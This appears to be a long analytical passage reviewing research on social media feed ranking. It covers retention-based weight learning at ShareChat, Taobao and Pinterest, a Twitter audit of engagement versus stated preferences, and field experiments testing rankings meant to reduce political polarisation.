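Such a bound is only useful if it holds as often as it is supposed to. Jeunen and colleagues found that the usual kind, which assumes that errors follow a bell curve, fails too often. This happens because, when a rule is unlike anything the platform has tried, reweighting draws nearly all the evidence from a handful of users with enormous multipliers, too few for the errors to average out into a bell curve. Jeunen and colleagues propose a correction that depends on the rule being evaluated, so the bound can be more conservative for a rule far from current practice than for one close to it.

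Retention is a slow and insensitive signal, so the method also needs a reward that responds faster and still tracks the target. Jeunen and colleagues report that their approach worked in simulations, on recorded data and in live experiments, and ShareChat has deployed it. The live experiments matter most, because recorded data can make a method look better than it is when its designers tuned it on similar records. However, the company ran these experiments against its own target, and nobody outside has repeated them.

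### Newer methods at Alibaba and Pinterest

Researchers have since built on ShareChat's approach and tried to get more out of ordinary data. *DCEO* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for product search on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. Taobao's existing score adds the logarithms of predicted clicks, purchases and so on, each with a fixed weight, which amounts to multiplying the predictions. The new system keeps those weights and adds another term, a weighted sum of predictions whose weights vary with the shopper and the search.

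Two networks train together to find those weights. The first generates the weights, and the second estimates what a shopper will do over the following days, given the average of the new term across everything she saw. The second network then estimates how much the outcome would grow if that average rose by a fixed percentage, and the first adjusts the weights to maximize that growth. For example, if a 10% rise in the average of one version of the term would lift purchases per shopper from 2.00 to 2.06, and the same rise for another version would lift them only to 2.02, the first version is better.

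The averages have to account for how many items each person looks at. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a platform that less often shows people items they dislike. People enjoy it more, look at more items, and may end up with more dislikes in total. The system therefore converts every shopper's average to what it would be at 100 items.

In a 41-day live test, the new term raised the total value of goods sold by 0.36% compared with a conventional term for predicted sales, which is decent evidence that the weights work. The claim in the paper's title that the method is "causal" is less certain, because the second network learns from ordinary shopping records, where the weights did not vary at random. The method adjusts for shoppers' profiles and past purchases, and assumes that no other factors bias its estimates.

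Pinterest, where people collect images called Pins, has studied which early actions deserve a weight at all. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) target a change of habit, in which someone who used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks uses it on at least three days in each of the next two. About 4% of these infrequent users made the change.

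Some signals predicted the opposite outcome once the researchers adjusted for how many Pins people had seen. Someone who usually clicks on 8 Pins out of 100 and today clicks on 10 out of 200 has clicked on more Pins but a smaller share of them. Users who clicked on more Pins than usual were more likely to become regular users, but those who clicked on a larger share than usual were less likely to. Lightly sampling many topics showed the same reversal. Saving Pins and following a trail of related Pins were good signs on both measures, which fits the workshop's pattern about effort and intent.

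Wang and colleagues used these results to give a recommended Pin credit for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session, giving less credit to later actions. Opening a Pin and leaving it within a second counts as a bad sign. Live tests improved both engagement and retention, and Pinterest now uses the signals in its home feed, search and notifications. The screening was fairly weak. Given one person who became a regular and one who did not, the model picked the right one 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers also describe the link from deeper actions to longer sessions to faster return as observational, so the live tests are the main evidence.

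### How long to wait for the answer

All of these methods require choosing when to measure the outcome, and that choice can reverse the answer. YouTube's penalty on tabloid-style videos had raised watch time by the third month, but a system that learned from three-week results would have removed the penalty.

No figure for YouTube's eventual gain is public. If watch time moved in a straight line from 0.5% down at three weeks to 0.3% up at three months, the effect would have turned positive in the tenth week. A 41-day test like Taobao's would still have shown a loss of about a quarter of a percent, and a launch test of one or two weeks would have ended before the recovery began.

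At Facebook, removing quality terms reduced activity, but the drop took more than a month, and perhaps as long as two years, to show. A company could in principle learn weights from two-year outcomes, but the records would describe the users, posts and competitors of two years ago. The company would also have to keep the randomised groups apart for two years, giving some people a feed it already suspects is worse.

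Neither case shows why the effect reversed. Users may need time to notice that the headlines keep disappointing them. If so, a company could measure a fast signal of disappointment, such as Pinterest's one-second visits, instead of waiting for the long-term effect. YouTube saw the same pattern when it added watch time to its ranking in 2012, with clicks falling at first and retention rising later. Three cases from two companies don't establish that favoring quality always helps in the long run, and companies have more reason to talk about the cases where it did.

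Companies also have incentives to end experiments early. *Better Feeds Algorithms That Put People First* (2025), from an expert group convened by KGI, an institute at Georgetown University, says that product teams are rewarded for short-term gains in usage. The group wants platforms to disclose both their weights and the long-term measures they use. Disclosing the weights alone would leave out the time horizon, and a team can turn a quality weight from positive to negative by ending the experiment sooner.

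### Why someone still has to choose the target

Once someone has fixed a target and a date, calculation can settle questions that committees answer badly. It can set the weight of a like relative to a survey prediction, show that a noisy signal deserves less weight than its faithfulness suggests, and rule out a promising result based on 100 users.

All of these calculations depend on the chosen target. Suppose people comment more on posts that bring them back the next day but less on posts they are glad to have seen, because they comment most when a post insults them. Let a comment have a variance of 0.02 and a faithfulness of +0.1 to returning and −0.1 to being glad, while a like keeps its values of 0.2 and 0.01 for both targets.

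| Target | Like | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| She comes back tomorrow | 20 | 5 |
| She is glad she saw the post | 20 | −5 |

Both rows have the same comments, noise and formula. More data would make the 5 and the −5 more precise but would not bring them closer together.

A company can use both targets, for example by maximising retention while setting a floor under the share of posts that people are glad to have seen, but it then has to choose the floor. Taobao's engineers can set their system to optimise for clicks, purchases or money spent, and it learns different weights for each. They tested it on money spent, which is a natural target for a shop, but a shopper trying to save might have chosen a different one.

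## Twitter's ranking compared with what users said they wanted

A feed could rank posts by what its users say they want to see. This would change little if people already want the posts they engage with. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether they do by comparing Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a newest-first list and asking people about the tweets in both (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). They preregistered the main comparisons, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, so they had little room to pick out striking results afterwards.

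### Ten tweets from each feed

The 806 participants were American adults who said they used Twitter at least a few times a week. Each installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their personalised feed while covering the screen, so they did not see the tweets before the survey. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. They could come back in each of four short periods, which gave 1,730 usable sessions.

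For each tweet, participants judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy its author was, and how it made them feel. If they considered it political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it attacked the other side, and how it made them feel about people on the left and right. Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, answering "no", "indifferent" or "yes".

Comparing Twitter's ranking with a newest-first list helps separate the ranking's effects from those of users' choices about whom to follow. Someone who follows angry columnists will see angry tweets in both feeds, so the difference between the feeds comes from Twitter's choices.

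The table gives the effect of the engagement ranking compared with the newest-first list, in standard deviations. For the middle four measures, the researchers counted every non-political tweet as zero.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | no clear difference |
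| Partisanship | +0.24 | – |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 | – |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | – |
| Reader's feelings about her own side | +0.08 | – |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

These numbers are easy to misread because the standard deviation is that of people's averages over about ten tweets, which vary much less than single tweets do. The 0.47 for anger corresponds to a rise from about 0.35 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 4, so most tweets in both feeds were not angry. According to the 2023 preprint by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, which has the same title, 62% of political tweets in the engagement feed expressed some anger, compared with 52% in the newest-first feed.

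Readers felt happier when they read tweets chosen by the engagement ranking, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because companies test their rankings for retention and people presumably return to things that cheer them up.

Participants wanted 65% of the tweets in the engagement feed and 63% of those in the newest-first feed, a tiny advantage for a ranking that holds attention so much better. They did not want 22% of the political tweets in the engagement feed, compared with 16% of those in the newest-first feed. Because the engagement feed still did better overall, it must have done slightly better on non-political tweets. The audit is therefore evidence of a problem with how engagement ranking handles political tweets, more than with engagement ranking in general.

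### What the audit compared

The audit did not record what participants clicked on or replied to, so it could not show that a participant engaged with a tweet and then said they did not want it. The evidence about behaviour comes from Twitter's ranking formula, which predicted engagement, and from Twitter's own experiments, in which that ranking increased the time people spent on the platform.

Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the engagement feeds, about 8% of the tweets shown there, and 151 times in the newest-first feeds. During the study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied. If the report was right, part of the measured effect came from a special rule for one account. About 77% of the participants leaned left, so they may have liked his tweets less than Twitter's users as a whole did.

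The comparison also covers a single moment. Over time, writers learn which posts the ranking promotes, and users follow accounts they found through it. Both would make the newest-first feed more like the engagement feed, so the audit would understate the ranking's total effect. X has since rebuilt its ranking system, so the exact figures apply only to the 2023 feed.

### A third ranking, made from the answers

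Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build another feed for each participant. They took the roughly 20 tweets the participant had rated and scored each as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no". The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the participant's stated-preference feed, with ties broken at random. They had not preregistered this part, so it calls for a little more caution.

They also tried a version that broke ties in favor of tweets that showed no hostility to political opponents. The table gives the average for each feed.

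| Feed | Author's anger (0 to 4) | Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | Hostile tweets per 100 | Wanted (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 0.35 | 0.94 | 8.5 | 0.51 |
| Engagement | 0.55 | 1.03 | 11.6 | 0.53 |
| Stated preference | 0.40 | 1.25 | 9.3 | 0.89 |
| Stated preference, ties broken by hostility | 0.34 | 1.28 | 5.4 | 0.90 |

The last column proves nothing by itself, because the stated-preference feed was made of tweets that people said they wanted and so was bound to score well there. The other columns show that its tweets were less angry and less hostile than the engagement feed's, and that they made readers happier. They were still slightly angrier than the newest-first feed's, probably because about half of the tweets available to choose from came from the engagement ranking.

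The tie-break, a lexicographic rule, removed over 40% of the remaining hostile tweets without making the selection any less wanted. It made a difference because ties were common. There were only three possible scores, and participants said "yes" to nearly two thirds of the tweets. A typical participant had about 11 wanted tweets for ten places, and many had more, so the tie-break could affect many of the selections. In general, a coarse survey answer leaves room for another goal, because a user who answers "yes" to two tweets hasn't said which she prefers.

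The plain stated-preference feed was less partisan than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, but attacks on the other side, which readers tolerated more, stayed about as common. The feed did not measurably improve how readers felt about the other side, compared with the engagement feed.

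The engagement feed showed left-leaning participants more from the other side, with right-leaning tweets making up 16% of political tweets, compared with 8% in the newest-first feed. For right-leaning participants, the share from the left was 21% in both. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) measured amplification only among accounts people followed, and found that for 51 far-left participants, Twitter amplified messages from far-left accounts by about 22%. The engagement feed in Milli's audit also included accounts participants didn't follow, so the two findings may be compatible. Twitter could have favoured like-minded accounts among those a user followed and still shown tweets from opponents the user didn't follow.

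The version with the tie-break avoided the extra exposure to the reader's own side. Both versions drew on a pool of about 20 tweets, and a platform with millions to choose from might find civil tweets from the other side that the reader would be glad to see. But a platform can't ask about each tweet before ranking it, so it would have to predict the answers. Such predictions tend to be noisy, so the gain in how much users wanted the tweets they were shown would probably be much smaller in a live version than in the table. Nobody scrolled through the stated-preference feed, so the audit doesn't show whether people would have used Twitter less.

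### Why people scroll past the point they want to

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a bowl of potato chips at a party to show how what people do can differ from what they want on reflection. A guest eats nearly all the chips, and the host, who wants her to be happy, refills the bowl. She may have been hoping the host would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

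Their model gives each user two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the post on the screen. If the post appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise "system 2", which is reflective and looks ahead, decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, accounting for the chance that system 1 may take over once the user is there.

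System 2 stops getting value from posts after some number of them, which varies from visit to visit. Later posts still take up the user's time. If each post has a probability p of getting system 1 to continue, the user sees an average of p / (1 − p) more posts after system 2 stops getting value.

Suppose each post is worth 2 units to a user until she has had enough, and the time each post takes would be worth 1 unit to her elsewhere. Her welfare from a visit is then 2 × the number of posts she wanted − the total number she saw. The table compares four versions of a feed using illustrative numbers.

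| Feed | Chance of hooking her | Posts she wanted | Extra posts | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| More gripping | 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| More worthwhile | 0.50 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 17 |
| Even more gripping | 0.95 | 10 | 19 | 29 | −9 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen the average session from 11 posts to 19, but one reduces welfare from 9 to 1 while the other raises it to 17. A launch test that measured only session length would score them equally. Even a company that cared only about its users' happiness would make this mistake if it took time spent as evidence of happiness.

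Retention isn't a safe guide either. In the model, a user opens the app whenever she expects a visit to leave her better off, so she keeps coming back to the second feed. With the fourth, she foresees a loss and quits altogether, so the average session of 29 posts never happens. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. (In real life, the value of doing something else changes from day to day, so visits would probably fall more gradually.)

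The result depends on what the extra posts are worth. If each were worth half a unit to her instead of nothing, the more gripping feed would still reduce her welfare, from 9.5 to 5.5. If they were worth more than the time they took, longer sessions would make her better off. Behaviour alone does not reveal that value, which is a reason to ask people, or at least collect other evidence.

The model also assumes that system 2's preferences are the user's real ones. This is reasonable for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but it is a judgement, made without argument, about which preferences should count.

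### Likes and replies differ

If the problem is impulsive behaviour, some actions should be better evidence than others of what people value. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences on X in autumn 2024. They asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed by posts in their feeds. They then correlated each user's stated values with those in the posts.

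Posts from accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the ones X was more likely to promote matched their values poorly, with an average correlation of −0.15 (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). In a second study, the correlation was again clearly negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans, so the mismatch is well supported only for Democrats.

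People's likes and reposts correlated with their values (0.22 to 0.41), but their replies hardly did (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), plausibly because people often reply to argue. Twitter's 2023 formula gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. If a similar ratio still applied in 2024, a user who argued with posts she disliked would have received more of them. That would also fit Milli's audit, in which left-leaning participants saw extra right-leaning tweets.

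However, the evidence about replies is limited, because Epstein and colleagues recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 (6.8%) were replies. They say the explanation still needs a causal test. Values are also an indirect measure of what someone wants from a feed, since a person who cares deeply about protecting nature may open X to follow football.

### Reasons to distrust the answers

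Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose more than what they say they want, because their answers may not predict what they do. Someone may say she doesn't want celebrity gossip because she wishes she had no interest in it, or because she thinks that's what the researchers want to hear. If she enjoys gossip and doesn't regret it, a feed based on her answer will be worse for her.

People also answer surveys carelessly. Milli's participants spent about half an hour answering questions about some 20 tweets. The researchers excluded 296 of the 2,026 completed surveys because the participant failed a check that asked about two tweets with an obvious political slant. Some bored participants surely passed, but random answers would affect both feeds alike and pull the difference between them towards zero. Carelessness is therefore a poor explanation for people wanting the engagement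 feed's political tweets less.

Participants may have given idealised answers. If they felt that they ought to disapprove of angry political tweets, the engagement feed, which had more of them, would score worse even if people secretly liked both feeds equally. The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, answer the questions about the tweets themselves, and it too found more anger and hostility in the engagement feed. Participants are therefore unlikely to have imagined the anger, but this doesn't show whether they sincerely disliked it.

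The wording of the question also affects the answers. "Tweets like this" could refer to the subject, the author or the tone, and a reader might want the news in a tweet but not its sneering tone. If participants answered the questions in the order Milli and colleagues list them, they had just considered whether the tweet was angry and whom it attacked, and may have given these features more weight than usual. Facebook's question about whether a post was good for the world would probably have produced a different ranking.

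Even sincere and careful answers can conflict with other goals. Results from the stated-preference feed suggest that people often still prefer their own political side after reflection. Milli and colleagues contrast this with a Facebook study by Agan and co-authors, in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. People may be happy to favour their own party even if they would be embarrassed to favour their own race.

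### Feeds that young adults built by hand

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave people more time to reflect, interviewing 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 for about an hour each. Each participant picked one of three invented users (a liberal activist, an undecided free thinker or a young conservative) and described what an ideal news feed for that person should value. The participant then built the feed by ranking 15 real Facebook posts and removing any that didn't belong.

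The researchers compared each participant's feed with one that sorted the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook. Their measure, rank-biased overlap, is higher when two lists agree more, especially near the top. Participants' feeds overlapped with the engagement feed less than random feeds did, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Participants tended to put the most engaging posts low down or leave them out; if they had simply ignored engagement, their feeds should have scored about the same as random ones. The sources they placed near the top were also more trustworthy.

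This result depends heavily on the 15 posts. The researchers deliberately included conspiracy theories, untrustworthy sources and fiercely partisan pages alongside good journalism and science. If the worst posts in such a collection are also the most popular, anyone trying to build a good feed will produce a ranking very different from the engagement ranking. With 15 posts from a user's own friends, the overlap might well have been higher than chance. The engagement feed was also the same for everyone, whereas a real platform predicts what each person will respond to.

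The study also cannot show how common the gap between behaviour and stated preference is, because the researchers left out four people who did not have one. They looked for the gap in an earlier survey, in which participants had one minute to react instinctively to eight posts and then divided ten coins among eight others according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. Anyone who engaged with a low-quality post but gave that kind of post at most one coin counted as having a gap. An even split would have given each post 1.25 coins, so giving one coin was weak evidence that someone did not want the post. This criterion was easy to meet, so it is not surprising that 34 of the 38 people who reached this stage met it.

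The interviews are better evidence of how people reason when balancing several goals. Participants wanted accuracy and a range of views, but they also kept posts they thought the invented user would find entertaining or relevant. Their feeds mixed left-leaning and right-leaning sources about as much as the engagement feed did, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that stated preferences need not create echo chambers. Milli's participants, who were rating tweets for themselves, rejected more of their political opponents' tweets. The balanced set of posts may explain part of the difference, but people may also choose more varied posts for someone else than for themselves. Asking the same people to build a feed for themselves and another for someone else would help to test this.

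## The Prosocial Ranking Challenge: testing social goals against time spent

None of the people who rated tweets or built feeds by hand went on to use the result. To find out how a different ranking changes people's attitudes and habits, researchers have to alter the feeds people open every day, and platforms rarely let outsiders do that. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) instead used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election.

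When a participant opened a feed on her computer, the extension sent the text of the first 45 or 50 posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before she saw them. Ads and pictures without text kept their places. The control group's posts also went to the server and came back unchanged with the same half-second delay, so a slower feed can't explain any difference between the groups. Everyone kept an ordinary feed for at least the first two weeks. Participants took surveys when they joined, in the week before the election and in the week before the January inauguration.

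### Five alternative rankings

According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the team found three of its rankings through a contest with $60,000 in prize money and chose the other two itself. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built the classifiers for those two and helped pay for testing them.

| Ranking | Change to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Reorders posts and comments by six constructive qualities |
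| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, but subtracts points for hostile qualities |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts with posts that defy party stereotypes |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces posts on politics and social issues with ones likely to appeal to both parties, and adds more if they make up less than 15% of the feed |
| Add News | Inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of a person's daily posts |

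The first two rankings are weighted sums. Jigsaw's classifiers score each post for reasoning, personal stories, affinity (references to shared interests or outlooks), compassion, respect and curiosity, and Uprank Bridging takes the average, which gives each quality a weight of 1/6. The second ranking subtracts two more averages:

Score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

The toxicity average covers four scores (toxicity, insults, identity attacks and threats), so each has a weight of −1/8. The persuasion average covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a third score that averages scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation, so these last three have weights of −1/18 each. The team merged them because they rose and fell together, and separate weights would have counted nearly the same thing three times.

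Suppose a cyclist posts a moving but furious story about a driver who nearly hit her, and the story competes with the bicycle guide (the scores are illustrative).

| Post | Bridging | Persuasion | Toxicity | Uprank Bridging | With Downrank Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furious story | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Bicycle guide | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The story wins under the first formula but loses under the second. Stray and colleagues don't derive the equal weights from data. A weight also works as intended only if its classifier measures the right quality. The researchers dropped a "nuance" classifier after finding that it mostly responded to comment length, so its weight would have applied mostly to length.

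Neither formula has a term for engagement. But the extension could only reorder the 50 or so posts that the platform's own ranking had already picked. It moved posts by about 30% of the batch's length on average, or 15 places in a batch of 50.

Diverse Approval comes closest to the original idea of bridging-based ranking, which favours posts valued by people who usually disagree. X's Community Notes applies a similar rule to the notes that users attach to posts. The experimenters had no votes showing which posts people valued, so they asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to guess how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post, on a scale from 1 to 5. A post needed at least 3 from both, and the lower score set its priority. A post with scores of 3 and 3 therefore passes, while one with 5 and 2 fails despite its higher average. The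 Chebyshev rule similarly judges an option by its worst result. The team did not systematically check the model's guesses against the opinions of real Democrats and Republicans.

Challenging Stereotypes used a larger model, GPT-4o, to find posts such as one reporting that Texas produces more solar energy than California. It set limits on qualities such as outrage-bait and pessimism, and ranked only posts within all of them. Add News took a quarter of its posts from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from moderate ones, and matched them to topics already in the person's feed.

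### The pooled results

Affective polarisation is the tendency to like one's own party and dislike the other. The experiment measured it by asking people how comfortable they were having friends from each party and how warmly they felt towards each party's voters. They rated warmth on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees, and the average gap between their ratings of the two parties' voters was about 40 degrees.

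The table compares all five rankings together with the control group. The intervals come from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation index (standard deviations) | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |
| Thermometer gap (degrees) | −1.48 | −3.02 to 0.06 |
| Reported experience on the platforms (standard deviations) | −0.038 | −0.062 to −0.014 |
| Wellbeing (standard deviations) | −0.003 | −0.040 to 0.034 |
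| Time on Facebook (minutes per day) | −0.37 | −0.62 to −0.11 |
| Time on Reddit (minutes per day) | −0.20 | −0.34 to −0.05 |
| Time on X (minutes per day) | +0.32 | 0.17 to 0.47 |
| Time on all three (minutes per day) | −0.19 | −0.40 to 0.03 |

(The last row is not the exact sum of the three above it, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

Stray and colleagues note that the thermometer gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so a fall of 1.5 degrees would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. The interval for the 1.5-degree fall barely includes zero. The estimates also suggest that people warmed to the other party and cooled towards their own by similar amounts, though neither change is clear on its own. Some readers will see less value in the cooling towards their own party.

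Wellbeing here means how often people had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives over the past two weeks. The experiment rules out an average effect on wellbeing much larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. But an effect as large as the one on polarisation is well within the interval, so the results do not show that the rankings reduced polarisation without affecting wellbeing. A later section covers the sample sizes needed to detect effects this small. The interval for knowledge of recent news is more than twice as wide.

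The team had registered ten primary outcomes in advance. If none of the rankings had any effect and the ten outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test. Neither the registration nor the paper mentions a correction for this. The simplest correction divides the threshold by ten, to 0.5%. The drop in reported experience, with a p-value of about 0.2%, passes this stricter test, but the polarisation result, at about 2%, does not.

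That correction is strict, and four of the five rankings were specifically meant to reduce polarisation, so it is reasonable to give polarisation more attention than the other nine outcomes. Even so, the best-supported survey finding is that the prosocial feeds made people's experience slightly worse.

### Five rankings with different effects

Pooling raises the sample size but averages the effects of rankings that worked quite differently. Asterisks mark effects statistically significant at the 5% level.

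| Ranking | Polarisation (95% interval) | Experience | Facebook, min/day | X, min/day | All three, min/day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009)* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.06 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.26 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | +0.06 |
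| Add News | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011)* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.03 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | −0.30* |

All five estimates for polarisation are negative, which is encouraging, but they share a control group. If that group became a little more polarised by chance, all five rankings would look better than they are. The intervals also overlap so much that the experiment can't show which ranking works best. Subtracting points for hostility may have helped, since only the version that did so had a clear effect, but the difference between the two bridging rankings could easily be due to chance.

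The experience index measures whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, that people may dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that these rankings may have replaced posts people valued with posts from accounts they didn't follow. The last explanation can't fully account for the decline, because Add News removed no posts and Diverse Approval replaced many without a clear drop in experience. The team also admits that it never ran a round of user testing on the rankings. A better-tested feed might avoid the problem. Northwestern University (2026) describes a study in which more diverse feeds cut exposure to toxic posts while people enjoyed the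 platform as much as before.

### Did the social goal cost engagement?

Use fell on two of the three platforms, as Stafford points out in *Another algorithm is possible*, although the paper's subtitle describes reducing polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". He speculates that X had steered its users so heavily towards infuriating posts that the new rankings were a relief, whereas Facebook and Reddit had not. That would fit the results for four of the rankings, but it fits Diverse Approval badly, because its users spent about a sixth less time on X. Stray and colleagues say they don't know why the platforms differed.

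The pooled figures for time match those for the two bridging rankings alone to within 0.001 minutes on every platform, even though the full analysis has nearly twice as many daily records. This is probably because the statistical method compares people on the same date who are the same number of days from their start date. Most of the control group was given a nominal start in September, when the bridging rankings began. The other three rankings began in October, so most of their users would have had no matching controls and would have contributed almost nothing to the estimate. A simple average of the five separate results gives a rise of 0.13 minutes on X, less than half the headline figure, and falls of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit.

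The study's public registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), lists total time across all three platforms as a primary measure of use and treats time on each platform as a breakdown. Total time fell by 0.19 minutes from an average of 8.7, or about 2%. The interval runs from a loss of 4.6% to a gain of 0.3%, so the data are compatible with no loss, but also with a loss about nine times as large as the initial 0.5% YouTube lost by demoting tabloid-style videos.

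The changes look small in minutes because participants used these sites so little on their computers, but time spent fell by 6.5% on Facebook and rose by 11% on X. Facebook's executives chose the weaker "bad for the world" demotion to protect sessions, so they probably would not have considered a 6.5% loss small.

In the paper, Stray and colleagues conclude more carefully that we can't assume every platform is already on the Pareto front between social benefit and business success. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't quite test it. Each participant had the same ranking on all three platforms, so we can't tell whether the changes on X, where use rose, helped reduce polarisation. X may also not have been trying to maximise time on desktop computers, since its 2023 formula gave far more weight to replies. The registration also lists a measure of retention, the share of people still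 using each platform in the fifth month, but the paper gives no result for it.

The study lost many participants, but there is little sign that the altered rankings caused this. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, just over half kept it for the week required to enter the sample, and 3,739 answered the final survey. The early dropouts left before anyone's feed had changed, so the rankings can't have been the reason. Later, people with altered feeds answered a follow-up survey at a rate within half a percentage point of the control group's. It is harder to know how well people willing to keep a researcher's extension for months represent everyone else.

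### A stronger dose on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues had used the same kind of extension for a narrower test in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). 1,256 American users of X completed a ten-day experiment in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight themes, such as hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged any post with at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

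After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension moved flagged posts far down some people's feeds and inserted extra ones into others' for a week. Each group had its own controls. People who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Because opposite changes had opposite results, this is good evidence that the posts themselves affect people's feelings towards the other party. People who saw fewer of these posts also reported less anger and sadness in short surveys inside the feed, but the survey after the experiment found no clear difference in emotions.

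Stray and colleagues compare Piccardi's 2.1 degrees with their own 1.5, but the two numbers measure different things. Piccardi's measures warmth towards the other party, while theirs measures the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. Part of that gap seems to have closed because people felt less warmly towards their own party.

Participants' exposure also differed. Piccardi and colleagues recruited people whose feeds were at least 5% political and told them to use X every day. Those participants had the site open for an average of 44 minutes a day. In the later experiment, participants averaged about 3 minutes a day on X and 9 across all three platforms. Given this difference, it is, if anything, surprising that the effects were so close.

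Piccardi and colleagues first reported that neither change had a significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, but cautioned that a larger study might find one. According to ScienceBlog's account of the version later published in *Science*, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but engaged at a slightly higher rate with the posts they saw. The same experiment could therefore support the claim that reducing hostile posts doesn't lower engagement or the claim that it lowers it slightly, depending on the version of the paper and the measure.

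### Would a platform get larger effects?

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives three reasons to expect a larger effect if a platform adopted these rankings for everyone. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. People who become less polarised also share less polarising material, which would then affect their friends. Journalists, politicians and other creators would change what they write to suit the new ranking.

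The argument about phones is the strongest. About half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, so the extension probably reached only a small part of what they saw. But if it reached more, reported experience and time on Facebook could also fall further.

Creators could respond to a new ranking formula by posting better or worse material. Facebook's 2018 formula had a similar aim, and political parties said they responded to it with harsher attacks. A formula that rewards personal stories and respectful language would presumably attract invented stories and empty courtesies. Like other experiments on individual viewers, this one couldn't detect such changes in what creators post.

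The team also describes the effects as sustainable, since a platform can leave a ranking on indefinitely. But the whole study lasted six months, and people had used the new feeds for three to four months by the final survey. When the pre-election survey opened, three of the rankings had been running for less than four weeks, and for only about eight days on Facebook. Stray and colleagues think users usually adjust within about three months, though the result of Facebook's test with fewer quality terms may have taken longer to change sign.

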